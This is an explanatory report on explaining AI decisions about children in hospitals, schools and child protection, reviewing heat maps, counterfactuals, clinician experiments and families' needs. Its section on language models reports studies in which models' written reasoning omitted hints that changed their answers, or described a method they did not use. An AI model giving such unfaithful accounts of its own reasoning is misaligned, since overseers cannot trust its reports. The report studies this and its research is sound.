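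The map is coarse because the grids have few cells, only 14 by 14 in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe. On an X-ray showing 14 centimetres of a child's forearm, each cell would cover a square centimetre, while a small fracture may be only a few millimetres across. The map also doesn't show what the network found in the bright region. If the wrist is bright, the network may have detected a fracture or mistaken a normal growth plate for one.

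A convincing map can also accompany a wrong prediction. *Development and validation of a deep learning model*, a study of tuberculosis screening for immigrants and refugees bound for the US, includes maps for ten X-rays that the model classified as abnormal, five correctly and five incorrectly. The maps highlight suspicious regions in both groups. A second mapping method mostly highlighted the same regions, but the two methods sometimes differed in how much of the lung they marked and how strongly.

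Heat maps can still show when a model reaches the right answer for the wrong reason. In *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians reviewed 100 heat maps for chest X-rays that a model had classified correctly. In 93, the model focused at least partly on the lungs or chest, but in nine the clinicians saw signs that it had relied on artefacts in the image. The review did not include misclassified X-rays, where a doctor would most need the map to reveal a mistake.

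### Maps that barely depend on the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether heat maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced its trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer, until all were random. A map that explains the network should change a great deal. Grad-CAM maps and simple maps of the network's sensitivity to each pixel changed this much, but two sharper-looking methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, produced almost the same maps as before. Those maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any training.

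Selvaraju and colleagues developed Guided Grad-CAM because Grad-CAM's maps were coarse, but the added detail made the maps more attractive and less informative about the model. Other methods, such as Integrated Gradients, fell in between. After much of the network had become random, Integrated Gradients still showed the outline of a bird but no longer marked the same parts as evidence for and against.

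Later researchers questioned the test itself. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) pointed out that the test images usually contained one central object, which even an untrained network might highlight. They trained a network on pairs of images in which only one counted, such as an espresso beside a baboon. Guided Backpropagation then highlighted the espresso in the trained network and both images in the untrained one, so it passed. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) found the opposite weakness, that uninformative maps can easily get high scores.

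The original test is therefore a poor way to rank methods, though a heat map that never changed when the model changed would still be useless as an explanation. Hospitals could learn more by planting a known flaw. They could train a copy of the model on X-rays in which every fracture image has a small mark in one corner, then check whether the heat map highlights the mark.

### When explanations disagree

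Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. All of them regularly used explanation methods, and 21 had often seen the methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. The methods picked different inputs as most important, ranked them differently or differed on whether an input raised or lowered the score. In one case, a bankruptcy was a reason to refuse a loan in one explanation and a reason not to refuse it in another.

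The researchers then showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, the participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or didn't know what to do. These participants used such tools in their jobs, and a head teacher or social worker would have even less basis for choosing between the explanations.

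Sarpong and Commey argue that many of these conflicts aren't real, because the methods calculate different things. They recommend first checking that both methods explain the same output, group the inputs the same way, use the same comparison group and treat unknown inputs alike. These checks don't address a family's worry that an agency with several explanations to choose from could pick the one that makes its decision look best. The agency could prevent this by choosing and publishing its method before it scores anyone.

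### The smallest change that would alter the result

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the result to change. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed explaining automated decisions this way. Software searches for the record closest to the person's own that would get a different result. Nobody has to understand the model, and the explanation can be a single sentence.

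The pupil with 57 points in the first example would avoid a flag with four fewer absences (49 points), with no failed course (47), without the change of school (42) or with a different postcode (49). Which of these is the smallest change depends on how the software measures distance. If it counts the inputs that change, all four are equal. If it treats a day of absence as a small step and a house move as a large one, it will choose the absences.

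"You would not have been flagged if you lived elsewhere" is useless as advice to a child, and so is "if you were a year older", which a model that uses age could easily produce. A child cannot undo past absences either, and a nine-year-old who misses school because a parent is ill may have little control over future ones. Developers can restrict the search to inputs that people can change, but the explanation would then omit the eight points added by the postcode, which a parent who thinks the score is unfair needs to know about. A school should therefore give families the full list of inputs that affected the result, and limit its advice to those that the child or family can change.

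Changing one input at a time can also produce combinations that no real child would have. For example, a model that uses age, height and weight might give a different result if a three-year-old's age were changed to eight, but a typical eight-year-old is taller and heavier. A counterfactual describes what would change the model's score, so a pupil who follows the advice may no longer be flagged but still drop out.

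### Reasons written by a language model

Large language models can write a fluent reason for any output, including a mark for an essay or a summary of a child's case. Kieser and colleagues point out that attribution methods are hard to apply to these models because the models have billions of parameters. They compare the models' written reasons with people's explanations of their own decisions, which are prone to faulty memory and reconstruction after the fact.

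Experiments have shown that the reasons a model gives can be wrong about what produced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%, so a teacher who read the reasoning would usually not have known that the hint had changed the answer.

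Another Anthropic study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), traced the calculations inside a smaller model as it added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the answer while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, its answer gave the method taught in schools, carrying the one, which is correct arithmetic but didn't describe the model's own calculation.

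Written reasoning is more informative when the model needs it to reach the answer. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found in 2025 that when hints were so complicated that models had to work through them in writing to use them, the reasoning nearly always revealed them. That is reassuring for long calculations but less so for a quick judgement about a pupil's essay, where a model may not need to write anything down. All these tests used models that have since been replaced, so the exact rates may no longer apply.

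Schools can test for influences that a model's stated reasons leave out. If they suspect that a marking system responds to pupils' names, they can submit the same essays under different names and compare the marks. Language models are safer when they only put another explanation, such as a list of Shapley values, into plain words, because staff can compare the text with the numbers.

### Should high-stakes decisions use only readable models?

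Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks institutions should stop trying to explain complex models in such cases. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that a post-hoc explanation can't match the original model everywhere, because if it did, nobody would need the original. The explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the user can't tell which. She also argues that complex models make errors in the data harder to spot, and that companies profit from keeping their models secret.

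Rudin's argument depends heavily on readable models being no less accurate than black boxes, which she says is usually true for records with meaningful entries, such as age or previous convictions. She cites a short list of rules, based on little more than a person's age and criminal history, that predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in US courts. She proposes that nobody use a black box for a high-stakes decision if a readable model performs equally well.

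Kieser and colleagues, by contrast, write that simple models generally predict poorly and complex ones better, but that a slightly less accurate model may be worth choosing if people can understand it. Wang and colleagues report that deep learning often beats the traditional risk scores in paediatric intensive care. But those scores use data from the first hours after admission, while the newer models can follow a child's vital signs continuously, so the comparison doesn't show how well a model people can understand would do with continuous data.

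The case for complex models is much stronger for images, sound and free text, where a single pixel or word means little by itself. Rudin's own group has built image models that compare parts of a picture with training examples, but a doctor still can't follow how such a model decides that two parts are similar.

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam also consider post-hoc explanations unreliable, but they argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) that hospitals should rely on rigorous testing instead. Doctors already prescribe some drugs without fully knowing how they work, because trials have shown that the drugs are effective.

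For school and county records, Rudin's proposal seems reasonable, because an agency can train a readable model and a complex one on the same data and publish the difference in accuracy. For X-rays, hospitals will have to rely more on testing. But the comparison with drugs holds only if the tests are like drug trials, which measure what happens to patients who get the treatment. The pneumonia models had been tested on past records, which included no patients with asthma whom a hospital had sent home on a model's advice.

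## Do explanations help professionals notice a wrong output?

The best experiments suggest that the kinds of explanations researchers have tested rarely help professionals notice a wrong output. To test this, researchers have to give people both correct and incorrect outputs, and compare those who see an explanation with those who don't. Few studies do this. Some only ask whether clinicians like an explanation, and others measure average accuracy with software that is mostly right.

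### Heat maps for a biased model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan ran such an experiment with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states, and published it in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. The clinicians read descriptions of adults with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. According to The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, each clinician assessed two patients without help, six with a model's predictions and one with advice from an imaginary colleague.

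For three of the six patients, the predictions came from a standard model, and for the other three, they came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One of these models gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over, according to Malcom and Smith's account for the university, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. About half of the clinicians also saw a heat map with each prediction. The biased models' maps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team expected clinicians to notice the problem and stop relying on the predictions.

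| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change from working alone |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 73.0% | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 points |
| Standard model and heat map | 77.4% | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 points |
| Biased model and heat map | 63.9% | −9.1 points |

The biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11 points, and the heat maps recovered only about two of those points. Even that gain could be due to chance. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the maps may have lowered accuracy slightly further or recovered much of the loss, but they probably didn't recover all of it. Clinicians lost accuracy mainly because they diagnosed diseases that the patients didn't have.

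This result is weaker evidence against explanations than some critics imply. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), which argues for verifying models rather than explaining them, cites the 9.1-point loss among clinicians who saw heat maps but not the larger loss among those who saw none. The heat maps barely helped clinicians when the model was biased, but the experiment doesn't show that they made clinicians' decisions worse.

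The study was also a web survey with no real patients, and the clinicians were younger than average. Nearly 67% of them didn't know that models could be systematically biased, according to Healthcare Dive. A doctor who doesn't expect a model to rely on the wrong part of an image might assume that a bright patch over a bone marks something she has missed. Most of the clinicians took part before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and they might be more suspicious of models now.

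### The apartment with three bathrooms

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a model is safer to use when people can read how it works. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model that computed a weighted sum of either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some participants saw the weights and others saw only the predicted price. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions.

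The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it greatly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the model's weights stayed closer to the wrong price than people who saw only the prediction, even though the weights showed the cause of the error. A second experiment with lower prices had the same result. For a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, seeing the weights made no significant difference to how far people departed from the model's price.

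People who saw the weights of the two-fact model were the best at guessing what it would predict, so they did understand it. The researchers suspected that the extra information distracted people from the apartment itself. In the fourth experiment, they told some participants that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared.

These participants were lay people pricing apartments for a small fee, and a doctor or teacher might do better in a familiar field. Still, the result limits the case for readable models. Experts who study such a model before it is used can find a bad rule, as doctors did with a rule about asthma and pneumonia. But a busy reviewer may still overlook a child whom a reasonable rule doesn't fit. A school could add a plain warning to unusual records, such as those of a pupil who missed a term for cancer treatment.

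### Better accuracy without better error detection

An explanation can make people more accurate on average without helping them notice errors. Suppose software gives 100 outputs, 80 right and 20 wrong, and a reviewer who rejects a wrong output always reaches the right answer. The table compares an explanation that only makes people more trusting with one that helps them notice errors.

| Explanation | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs rejected | Correct decisions |
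|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 64 |
| Persuasive | 64 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 70 |
| Exposes errors | 56 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 70 |

The two explanations would look equally good in a study that reported only accuracy, even though reviewers given the persuasive one let through 14 errors instead of six. The persuasive explanation does as well on accuracy only because the software is usually right. In the earlier physics example, only 30 of the 80 flags were correct. If an explanation led teachers to act on an extra 10% of all flags, they would help three more pupils who were going to fail and act on five more false alarms.

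This makes several encouraging studies hard to interpret. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only correct advice, so people could have improved just by agreeing with it more often. A systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans alone, then with a model's prediction, and then with both the prediction and a heat map. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction, but adding the heat map raised it only to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement. The review rated only eight studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. One of these was a survey in which 97 clinicians rated heat maps highly for clarity and trustworthiness, but such ratings are weak evidence that they would catch an error.

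Two recent experiments reported results separately for right and wrong outputs. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations in ordinary language raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) showed people a prediction and then an explanation of it. When the prediction was wrong, their accuracy was about 34% both before and after the explanation.

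Some people do benefit from explanations. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites research by Gaube and colleagues in which less experienced clinicians benefited the most and experts did not benefit significantly. It also cites a study in which radiologists were more accurate with explanations that pointed to features of the individual image than with comparisons to typical examples. But in experiments on skin conditions by Xu and colleagues, described in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), explanations increased automation bias among lay people, while experienced doctors were better at resisting wrong advice. If junior doctors differ from senior ones in the same way, they may benefit the most from correct explanations but also be the most easily misled by wrong ones.

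### When a wrong answer comes with a citation

Language models can support their answers with sources, which a doctor can check more easily than a heat map. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each answered 16 questions alone, then saw the model's answer with its citations, judged whether the citations supported it and gave a final answer. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their wrong answers but also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

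In 48 cases, the doctor's first answer was right and the software's was wrong. She kept her answer in 23 of the 25 cases where she thought none of the citations supported the software's answer, but in only eight of the 23 where she thought at least one did.

The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't randomly assign supportive citations. A doctor who already found the wrong answer convincing may have been more likely to think the citations supported it. Even so, checking the citations was useful on average, because the software was right 92.9% of the time when most doctors saw support and 65.8% when they didn't. Portincasa, Khalil and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care*, warn of "apparent transparency", where citations make an answer look better founded than it is. For example, an accurate quotation may omit contrary evidence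 or come from a guideline for adults.

Other trials suggest that doctors struggle to tell a language model's good answers from its bad ones. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two. In the first, a randomised trial, access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning. In the second, from 2026, doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, but they still weren't clearly better than the AI alone. They should have been better than it if they had kept its right answers and corrected many of its wrong ones.

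### Asking for a judgement first, or showing uncertainty

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides remedies for overreliance into those that help people understand the system and those that make them consider the evidence. The simplest way to make people consider the evidence is to ask for their own judgement before showing them the output. In their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people price every apartment before they saw the model. Those who then saw the model's weights corrected its mistakes better than similar people in the earlier experiments, perhaps because they had already noticed the odd apartments. This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to estimate first.

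A first judgement also gives the hospital a record of what the doctor thought without the software. But it takes time, and it doesn't stop people from changing their minds for bad reasons. The doctors in the dermatology study all answered first, and they still gave up 17 of their 48 right answers when the software was wrong.

Showing a model's uncertainty could help reviewers spend their limited time on the cases that need it. If 15 of a model's 20 errors are among its 30 least certain outputs, a reviewer who examines only those 30 cases closely could catch most of the errors. This works only if the model is uncertain when it is wrong. Jabbour's biased model gave very old patients a high likelihood of pneumonia, so the likelihood it showed was misleading. A model trained on adults could be just as confident and wrong about a toddler, so software also needs a separate check for patients unlike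 those in its training data.

### Little evidence from paediatrics or schools

None of these experiments tested paediatricians on explanations of right and wrong outputs about children. A planned study at Boston Children's Hospital will come closer. Its registry entry, *Effect of Predictive Model on ED Physician Assessments of Patient Disposition*, describes a test in which 10 emergency physicians will estimate how likely patients are to need admission, then see a model's prediction with the factors behind it and estimate again. The hospital will compare its original model with a version adjusted to work equally well for different groups of patients. The physicians will assess only patients they aren't treating, so the predictions can't affect anyone's care.

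In earlier work at the hospital, physicians predicted admission correctly 66% of the time, the model 73%, and a statistical combination of the two 86%. Physicians and the model therefore seem to make different mistakes, and a physician who knew when to trust the model could be more accurate than either alone. But the new study won't show whether explanations help with that, because physicians will see an explanation whichever version of the model they use. The study has no results yet. When Boston Children's Hospital updated the entry in April 2026, it planned to start the study in January 2027.

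Researchers have hardly tested teachers, and don't seem to have published any experiment that gave teachers correct and incorrect grades or risk scores, with and without explanations. Results from medicine may not apply to teachers. A teacher who has taught a pupil for months knows things that aren't in the software's data, while an emergency doctor may have only just met the child. But a teacher checking 30 automatically marked essays in an evening may have little time to use that knowledge. To test this cheaply, researchers could take essays whose marks several examiners agree on, change some of the marks, and give half of the teachers a written reason for each one.

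### Do clinicians need explanations at all?

Much of this evidence supports Ghassemi and colleagues, who want hospitals to rely on rigorous testing, and the philosopher Alex London, who argued similarly in 2019 for putting proven accuracy before explanation. For example, clinicians shown heat maps didn't notice the bias in Jabbour's models, but a simple comparison of predictions and diagnoses in patients over 80 would have exposed the pneumonia rule.

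But validation gives only average error rates, and developers have often not done it for children, as the figures on imaging devices showed.

Explanations can also be part of validation. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (Abgrall, Holder and colleagues, 2024) describes a model for predicting deaths in intensive care that treated a priest's visit as a strong warning sign, which researchers discovered by examining how the model worked. *Deciphering the influence of demographic factors on the treatment of pediatric patients* (2025) compared Shapley values across many visits to a paediatric emergency department and found that a non-urgent triage score counted more heavily against admission for Black and Hispanic children than for white children. These researchers had time and many cases to compare, which clinicians don't have in the middle of a shift.

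Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022) argue in *To explain or not to explain?* that the need for explanations depends on how well a system has been validated, who uses it and what part it plays in the decision. Their example is software in Copenhagen that analyses emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It recognised more cases than dispatchers did, and faster. But in a randomised trial, dispatchers who received its alerts did not recognise a significantly larger share of cases than those who didn't, because they rarely acted on the alerts adequately. Amann and colleagues suggest that dispatchers may have distrusted the software because it raised many false alarms and did not explain its alerts.

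Here dispatchers relied on the system too little, so an explanation that made them trust it more might save lives. It would probably also lead them to act on more false alarms, but needless chest compressions usually do far less harm than leaving a cardiac arrest untreated. In child protection, acting on a false alarm can mean investigating an innocent family, so the same kind of explanation could do more harm than good.

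Abgrall and colleagues also make arguments that don't depend on accuracy. Patients may need to understand a recommendation before they can consent to it, and experiments on clinicians' mistakes can't settle what families are owed. They also raise the more difficult question of how doctors can take responsibility for decisions based on models they don't fully understand. But if a heat map doesn't help a doctor recognise a wrong prediction, giving her the map doesn't make it fairer to blame her for following the prediction. It would be fairer to hold her responsible if the hospital had told her how often the model is wrong for children of that age, and had given her the time to examine the child and the authority to overrule the model.

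## What do children and parents need from an explanation?

Children and parents mostly say they want to know whether a hospital used software, how accurate it is and whether a doctor checked the result. They differ more on how much they want to hear about the reasons for the result. Most of this evidence comes from asking people about imaginary situations, and researchers have rarely tested whether families understand the explanations they receive.

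### What children say they want

Lee, Salami and colleagues (2024), in *How I would like AI used for my imaging*, collected 171 responses to an online UK survey from people aged 6 to 23. When receiving their scan results, 71.3% of respondents wanted to know how accurate the AI software was, and 63.7% wanted staff to ask their permission before using it. If software were better at reading scans, 53.8% would still want a doctor or nurse to check their bone scans, and 70.2% would want this for cancer scans.

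The average respondent was 19, so the results apply more to young adults than to children. The researchers emailed 200 schools and student unions at 100 universities. They wrote the questions for a reading age of about 10, so a six-year-old would have needed an adult's help.

The paper also reports that 64.3% wanted human oversight, but they agreed with a stricter statement, that AI should "only be used to check human judgement, not act by itself". If software reads every X-ray first and a doctor confirms the result, the hospital has human oversight, but not the kind these respondents asked for.

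In interviews for *Perspectives of Youths on the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Thai, Tsiandoulas and colleagues (2023) told stories about invented patients to 28 people aged 10 to 17 who had received care at SickKids or an affiliated clinic. Only six were aged 10 to 12. Most forgave doctors for making mistakes, but not for relying on software without seeing the patient. An 11-year-old called such a doctor "lazy". Some thought the doctor should examine the patient before looking at the software's output, while others only wanted the examination to come before any decision.

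*Engaging children and young people on the potential role of artificial intelligence* (Visram, Leyden and colleagues, 2022) describes a one-hour online workshop with 21 young research advisers, aged 10 to 21, from Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. The advisers asked whether doctors could overrule the software and what would happen if it made a mistake. They advised hospitals to be open about using it and to discuss its failures, and how staff resolved them, as well as its successes. They had volunteered because AI in medicine interested them, so other patients may have fewer questions.

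For *Children and adolescents' views on artificial intelligence in pediatric healthcare*, Reinhart, Kerth and colleagues (2026) discussed two imaginary health apps with 58 people aged 8 to 17 in and around Düsseldorf. All age groups wanted the apps to give a probability with each finding, and to warn them about serious diseases even when the probability was low. But adolescents didn't want to hear about remote risks they could do nothing about.

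Many participants, especially older ones, asked for explanations of the software's conclusions, data sources and possible errors. Others preferred simple, optional explanations. Yet the researchers conclude that participants wanted to know whether doctors used AI "without explicitly demanding detailed explanations". A short explanation with the option to ask for more would probably suit both groups.

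Only 10 of the 58 participants were under 12, and nine of those were girls. Doctors led the discussions, which may have discouraged participants from criticising doctors. None of these four studies covered risk scores in schools or child protection, where children may care less about bedside manner and more about who sees the score.

### What parents say they want

Earlier research summarised by Visram and colleagues found that parents care about accuracy, privacy, a share in decisions, convenience, cost, human contact and social justice. Their children may want different things. In an international survey by the engineering association IEEE, nearly half of millennial parents were comfortable leaving their child with an AI-powered virtual nurse during a hospital stay. The young advisers at Great Ormond Street gave AI-powered nurses an average comfort score of 2.4 out of 10, the lowest of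 nine scenarios. The two groups answered different questions, so the size of the gap means little, but a hospital that consults only parents could miss a strong objection from patients.

Parents may also want more detail. Reinhart and colleagues contrast their participants' modest demands for explanation with an earlier study of parents.

### What children understand

A child can ask for a probability without knowing what 10% means. Children also have mistaken ideas about the software. *Alexa doesn't have that many feelings* (Andries, 2023) found, through questionnaires and interviews, that Scottish children aged 6 to 11 lacked an accurate understanding of data privacy and security and thought it was wrong to be rude to voice assistants. *Children's Mental Models of AI Reasoning* (2025) cites research in which children aged 3 to 8 didn't consistently distinguish human minds from those of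 conversational AI. It also reports that older children don't always have a better understanding of how AI works than younger ones, so age is only a rough guide to what a child will follow.

One experiment tested whether an explanation helped children. In *Using explainability to help children understand Gender Bias in AI*, 78 children aged 10 to 14 used an educational program whose image classifier displayed Grad-CAM heat maps with its predictions. They became significantly better at recognising predictions biased by gender. This is encouraging, but finding a pattern of bias in a lesson is different from understanding a result about oneself while ill. The experiment also included no children under 10.

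To understand a counterfactual explanation, such as "you would not have been flagged if you had missed fewer lessons", a child must also be able to reason about how the past could have gone differently. Children develop this ability at some point between the ages of 5 and 12, according to a research review cited in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026). This means that only some seven-year-olds will understand such an explanation.

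Even experienced adults can misread an explanation of what would have changed a decision. In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022) asked eight US judges to think aloud while using a tool that assesses defendants before trial. The tool showed how its recommendation would change if facts about the defendant were different. At first, the judges mistook these hypothetical facts for real ones. A worried parent who hears "if her oxygen level had been 96%" could easily make the same mistake and think a nurse had measured 96%.

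An explanation that gives a range of values, such as "Any oxygen level above 94% would not have set off the alert," may be clearer than one that gives a single number. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), participants estimated house prices and guessed what a model would predict. Compared with no explanation, only counterfactuals that gave a range of values improved both their understanding of the model and their willingness to let it make the estimate. The study didn't test parents or children.

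The lack of tests is part of a wider problem. Saha and colleagues reviewed 100 studies of young people and AI and found that, for most of the risks, researchers had proposed safeguards but built few of them and evaluated even fewer.

### Information about the process, or reasons for the decision?

The information that Sezgin and Boch recommend giving families is mostly procedural, such as who can overrule the software. It answers many of the questions that children ask. It also helps a family decide whether to trust the hospital's use of software at all, a purpose that Huang and Grote call justification. They argue that experts should assess a model's reliability and the public should be able to rely on the result, because ordinary people can't reasonably be expected to make that assessment themselves. A parent can benefit from knowing that the hospital tested its software on children, even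 if the parent never sees the test data.

But procedural information does little to help a pupil who thinks her dropout score is wrong. She may learn that the school used software, that it is right 80% of the time and that the head teacher can overrule it, and still have no reason to give the head teacher for overruling it. According to Huang and Grote, a person contesting a decision needs information that gives them a basis for demanding that the institution revoke or review it. The information only has to show a serious possibility of error, not prove that the decision was wrong.

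Wachter and colleagues hoped that counterfactual explanations would meet this need. Huang and Grote are more pessimistic, because a single counterfactual is often the wrong one. A rejected job applicant may be told that another year of experience would have changed the result, but not that being white would have changed it too. The applicant could use the first fact in the next application and the second in a complaint, so an employer who wants to avoid complaints will prefer to disclose the first.

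Giving people every relevant counterfactual isn't practical either. A model might treat girls and disabled pupils fairly as groups but give disabled girls higher risk scores, so an investigator would have to test combinations of characteristics as well as each one alone. Three characteristics make seven sets to test, and 10 make 1,023.

Even the right counterfactual may mean nothing to someone without specialist knowledge. In an example from Huang and Grote, software predicts that a man has a high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan, and vegan diets often contain little iron. But he has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that in his case requires him to limit iron, so the pattern probably doesn't apply to him. He can argue this only if he knows how diet, iron and his illness are connected. A child in the same position would depend on a parent or doctor to notice that the prediction might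 be wrong.

They propose that the institution ask people to check their records for mistakes. To catch other errors, people should be able to put their own "what if" questions to the model, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the subject. The institution would have to limit the number of questions, because unlimited answers could reveal other people's private data or allow someone to copy the model. A school probably couldn't afford this for every pupil with a red mark. Showing every family the record behind the score is much cheaper, and the school could save the case worker for families who dispute it.

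Families disputing a decision need reasons most, and some laws entitle them to reasons, but reasons can also be useful in ordinary care. If a parent learns that the software marked an area low in her son's right lung, she may remember that he had pneumonia there last month, which can leave a shadow on an X-ray for weeks. Mentioning this could prevent a wrong decision, even though she isn't contesting one.

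### When parent and child want different things

A child's right to be informed and to have a say grows with the child's maturity, a principle lawyers call evolving capacities. Asking for a child's assent alongside a parent's permission makes sense only if the child's answer can change what happens. If a hospital runs software on every X-ray whatever the patient says, staff should tell a seven-year-old what will happen and offer her a choice she really has, such as where to sit.

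Setting one age at which children should decide alone is hard. In the Düsseldorf discussions, each age group thought its own age was appropriate. Thai and colleagues asked what should happen when a patient and parents disagree about joining a study of AI. Participants suggested first asking both sides for their reasons, but thought the patient's reasonable wishes should prevail, except perhaps for very young children. All the participants were young people capable of consenting for themselves, so less mature children may not share this view.

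Explanations can also reveal secrets. One young adolescent in Düsseldorf imagined walking past a smoker and having an app detect the nicotine and tell her parents that she had been smoking. Similarly, suppose a prescription for contraception raises a 15-year-old's risk score for some illness. If the hospital's website lets parents see the main reasons for the score, they will learn about the prescription. Sezgin and Boch recommend that hospitals plan for parents' access and adolescents' confidentiality before they introduce software. For explanations, this means deciding which inputs each reader may see.

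Keeping everything from parents would be dangerous. Participants of all ages in Düsseldorf agreed that the software should automatically report critical findings to people who could help, and one child pointed out that an illness could get worse if the patient kept it secret. Most participants also wanted a clinician to tell parents about findings before telling the child. A hospital could follow that preference for young children but ask adolescents whom they want in the room.

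In child protection, a parent under investigation needs to know the reasons for a decision in order to respond to it, but a full list of reasons might reveal what the child told a teacher. The agency may have to explain the decision to the parent and the child separately and withhold details that could put the child at risk.

### One X-ray, four explanations

Suppose that software marks possible pneumonia low in the right lung on a child's chest X-ray. It gives a score of 0.62, above its alert threshold of 0.50. Suppose also that it is as accurate as CAD4Kids, a real system that had a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 80% for pneumonia in children, according to *Artificial intelligence in paediatric chest imaging* (Muringathuparambil, Maharaj and colleagues, 2026). If 200 of every 1,000 children who have an X-ray have pneumonia, the software will flag 152 of them and miss 48. It will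 also flag 160 of the 800 who don't have it.

A family that asks how accurate the software is could therefore get two different but true answers. The software classifies 792 of the 1,000 children correctly (79%), but only 152 of its 312 flags are correct (49%). The parent of a flagged child needs the second figure. The parent of an unflagged child should know that about 7 in 100 unflagged children have pneumonia anyway, and what symptoms to watch for. Staff shouldn't give families the score itself, because many would take 0.62 to mean a 62% chance of pneumonia.

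The radiologist needs details that help her judge whether this particular mark is wrong:

> This X-ray may show pneumonia in the right lower zone. Its score is 0.62, above the threshold of 0.50. The score is not a probability. In our test on 1,000 children, sensitivity was 76%, specificity was 80% and 49% of flags were correct. We did not test children who had had chest surgery. This X-ray is rotated, so errors are more likely. Please record your own reading before you open the heat map.

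The warning about rotation reflects a real weakness in some models. Muringathuparambil and colleagues tested a general-purpose model that found an object stuck in a patient's oesophagus on an upright X-ray but missed it on a rotated X-ray taken with the patient lying down.

A parent needs to know what the software found, how far to believe it, who decides and what she can add:

> A computer program helped us check your daughter's X-ray. It marked an area low in her right lung that could be pneumonia. It is often wrong. Of every 100 children whose X-rays it marks here, about 49 have pneumonia and 51 don't. A radiologist has looked at the X-ray too, and the doctor will examine your daughter before deciding on treatment. Either of them can overrule the program. The program doesn't have her medical history, so please tell us if she has had pneumonia recently. You can ask to see the X-ray or to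 speak to another doctor.

If the patient is 15, the doctor should speak to her directly and offer some privacy:

> A computer program marked a spot low in your right lung. That can mean pneumonia, but about half the people the program marks don't have it, so I'm going to examine you before I decide. I also need to ask about smoking and vaping. We can talk without your parents in the room, and I'll tell you first what I can keep private. I can show you the spot if you like, and you can ask me anything about the program.

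A seven-year-old needs to know what will happen next and that she isn't in trouble:

> We took a picture of the inside of your chest. A computer put a mark on one part of it. Sometimes it marks the wrong part, so I'm going to listen to your chest to find out more. You haven't done anything wrong. Would you like to sit on the bed or on Dad's lap?

This version avoids saying that the computer "thinks" she is ill, since young children may believe it has a mind. Muringathuparambil and colleagues suggest that software could translate explanations for parents or read them aloud. But the model they tested invented findings and described them fluently, so staff should approve the wording first.

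### Checking that each person has understood

Asking "Do you understand?" is a poor test because people often say yes to be polite. Staff can instead ask them to explain the result in their own words, a method called teach-back, or to apply it to an invented case. A hospital would have to test the example questions below before using them.

| Person | Question or task | Sign of a misunderstanding |
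|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | Read a set of practice X-rays, some with wrong marks | She accepts wrong marks about as often as right ones |
| Parent | "What will you tell the family at home?" | "The computer found pneumonia" |
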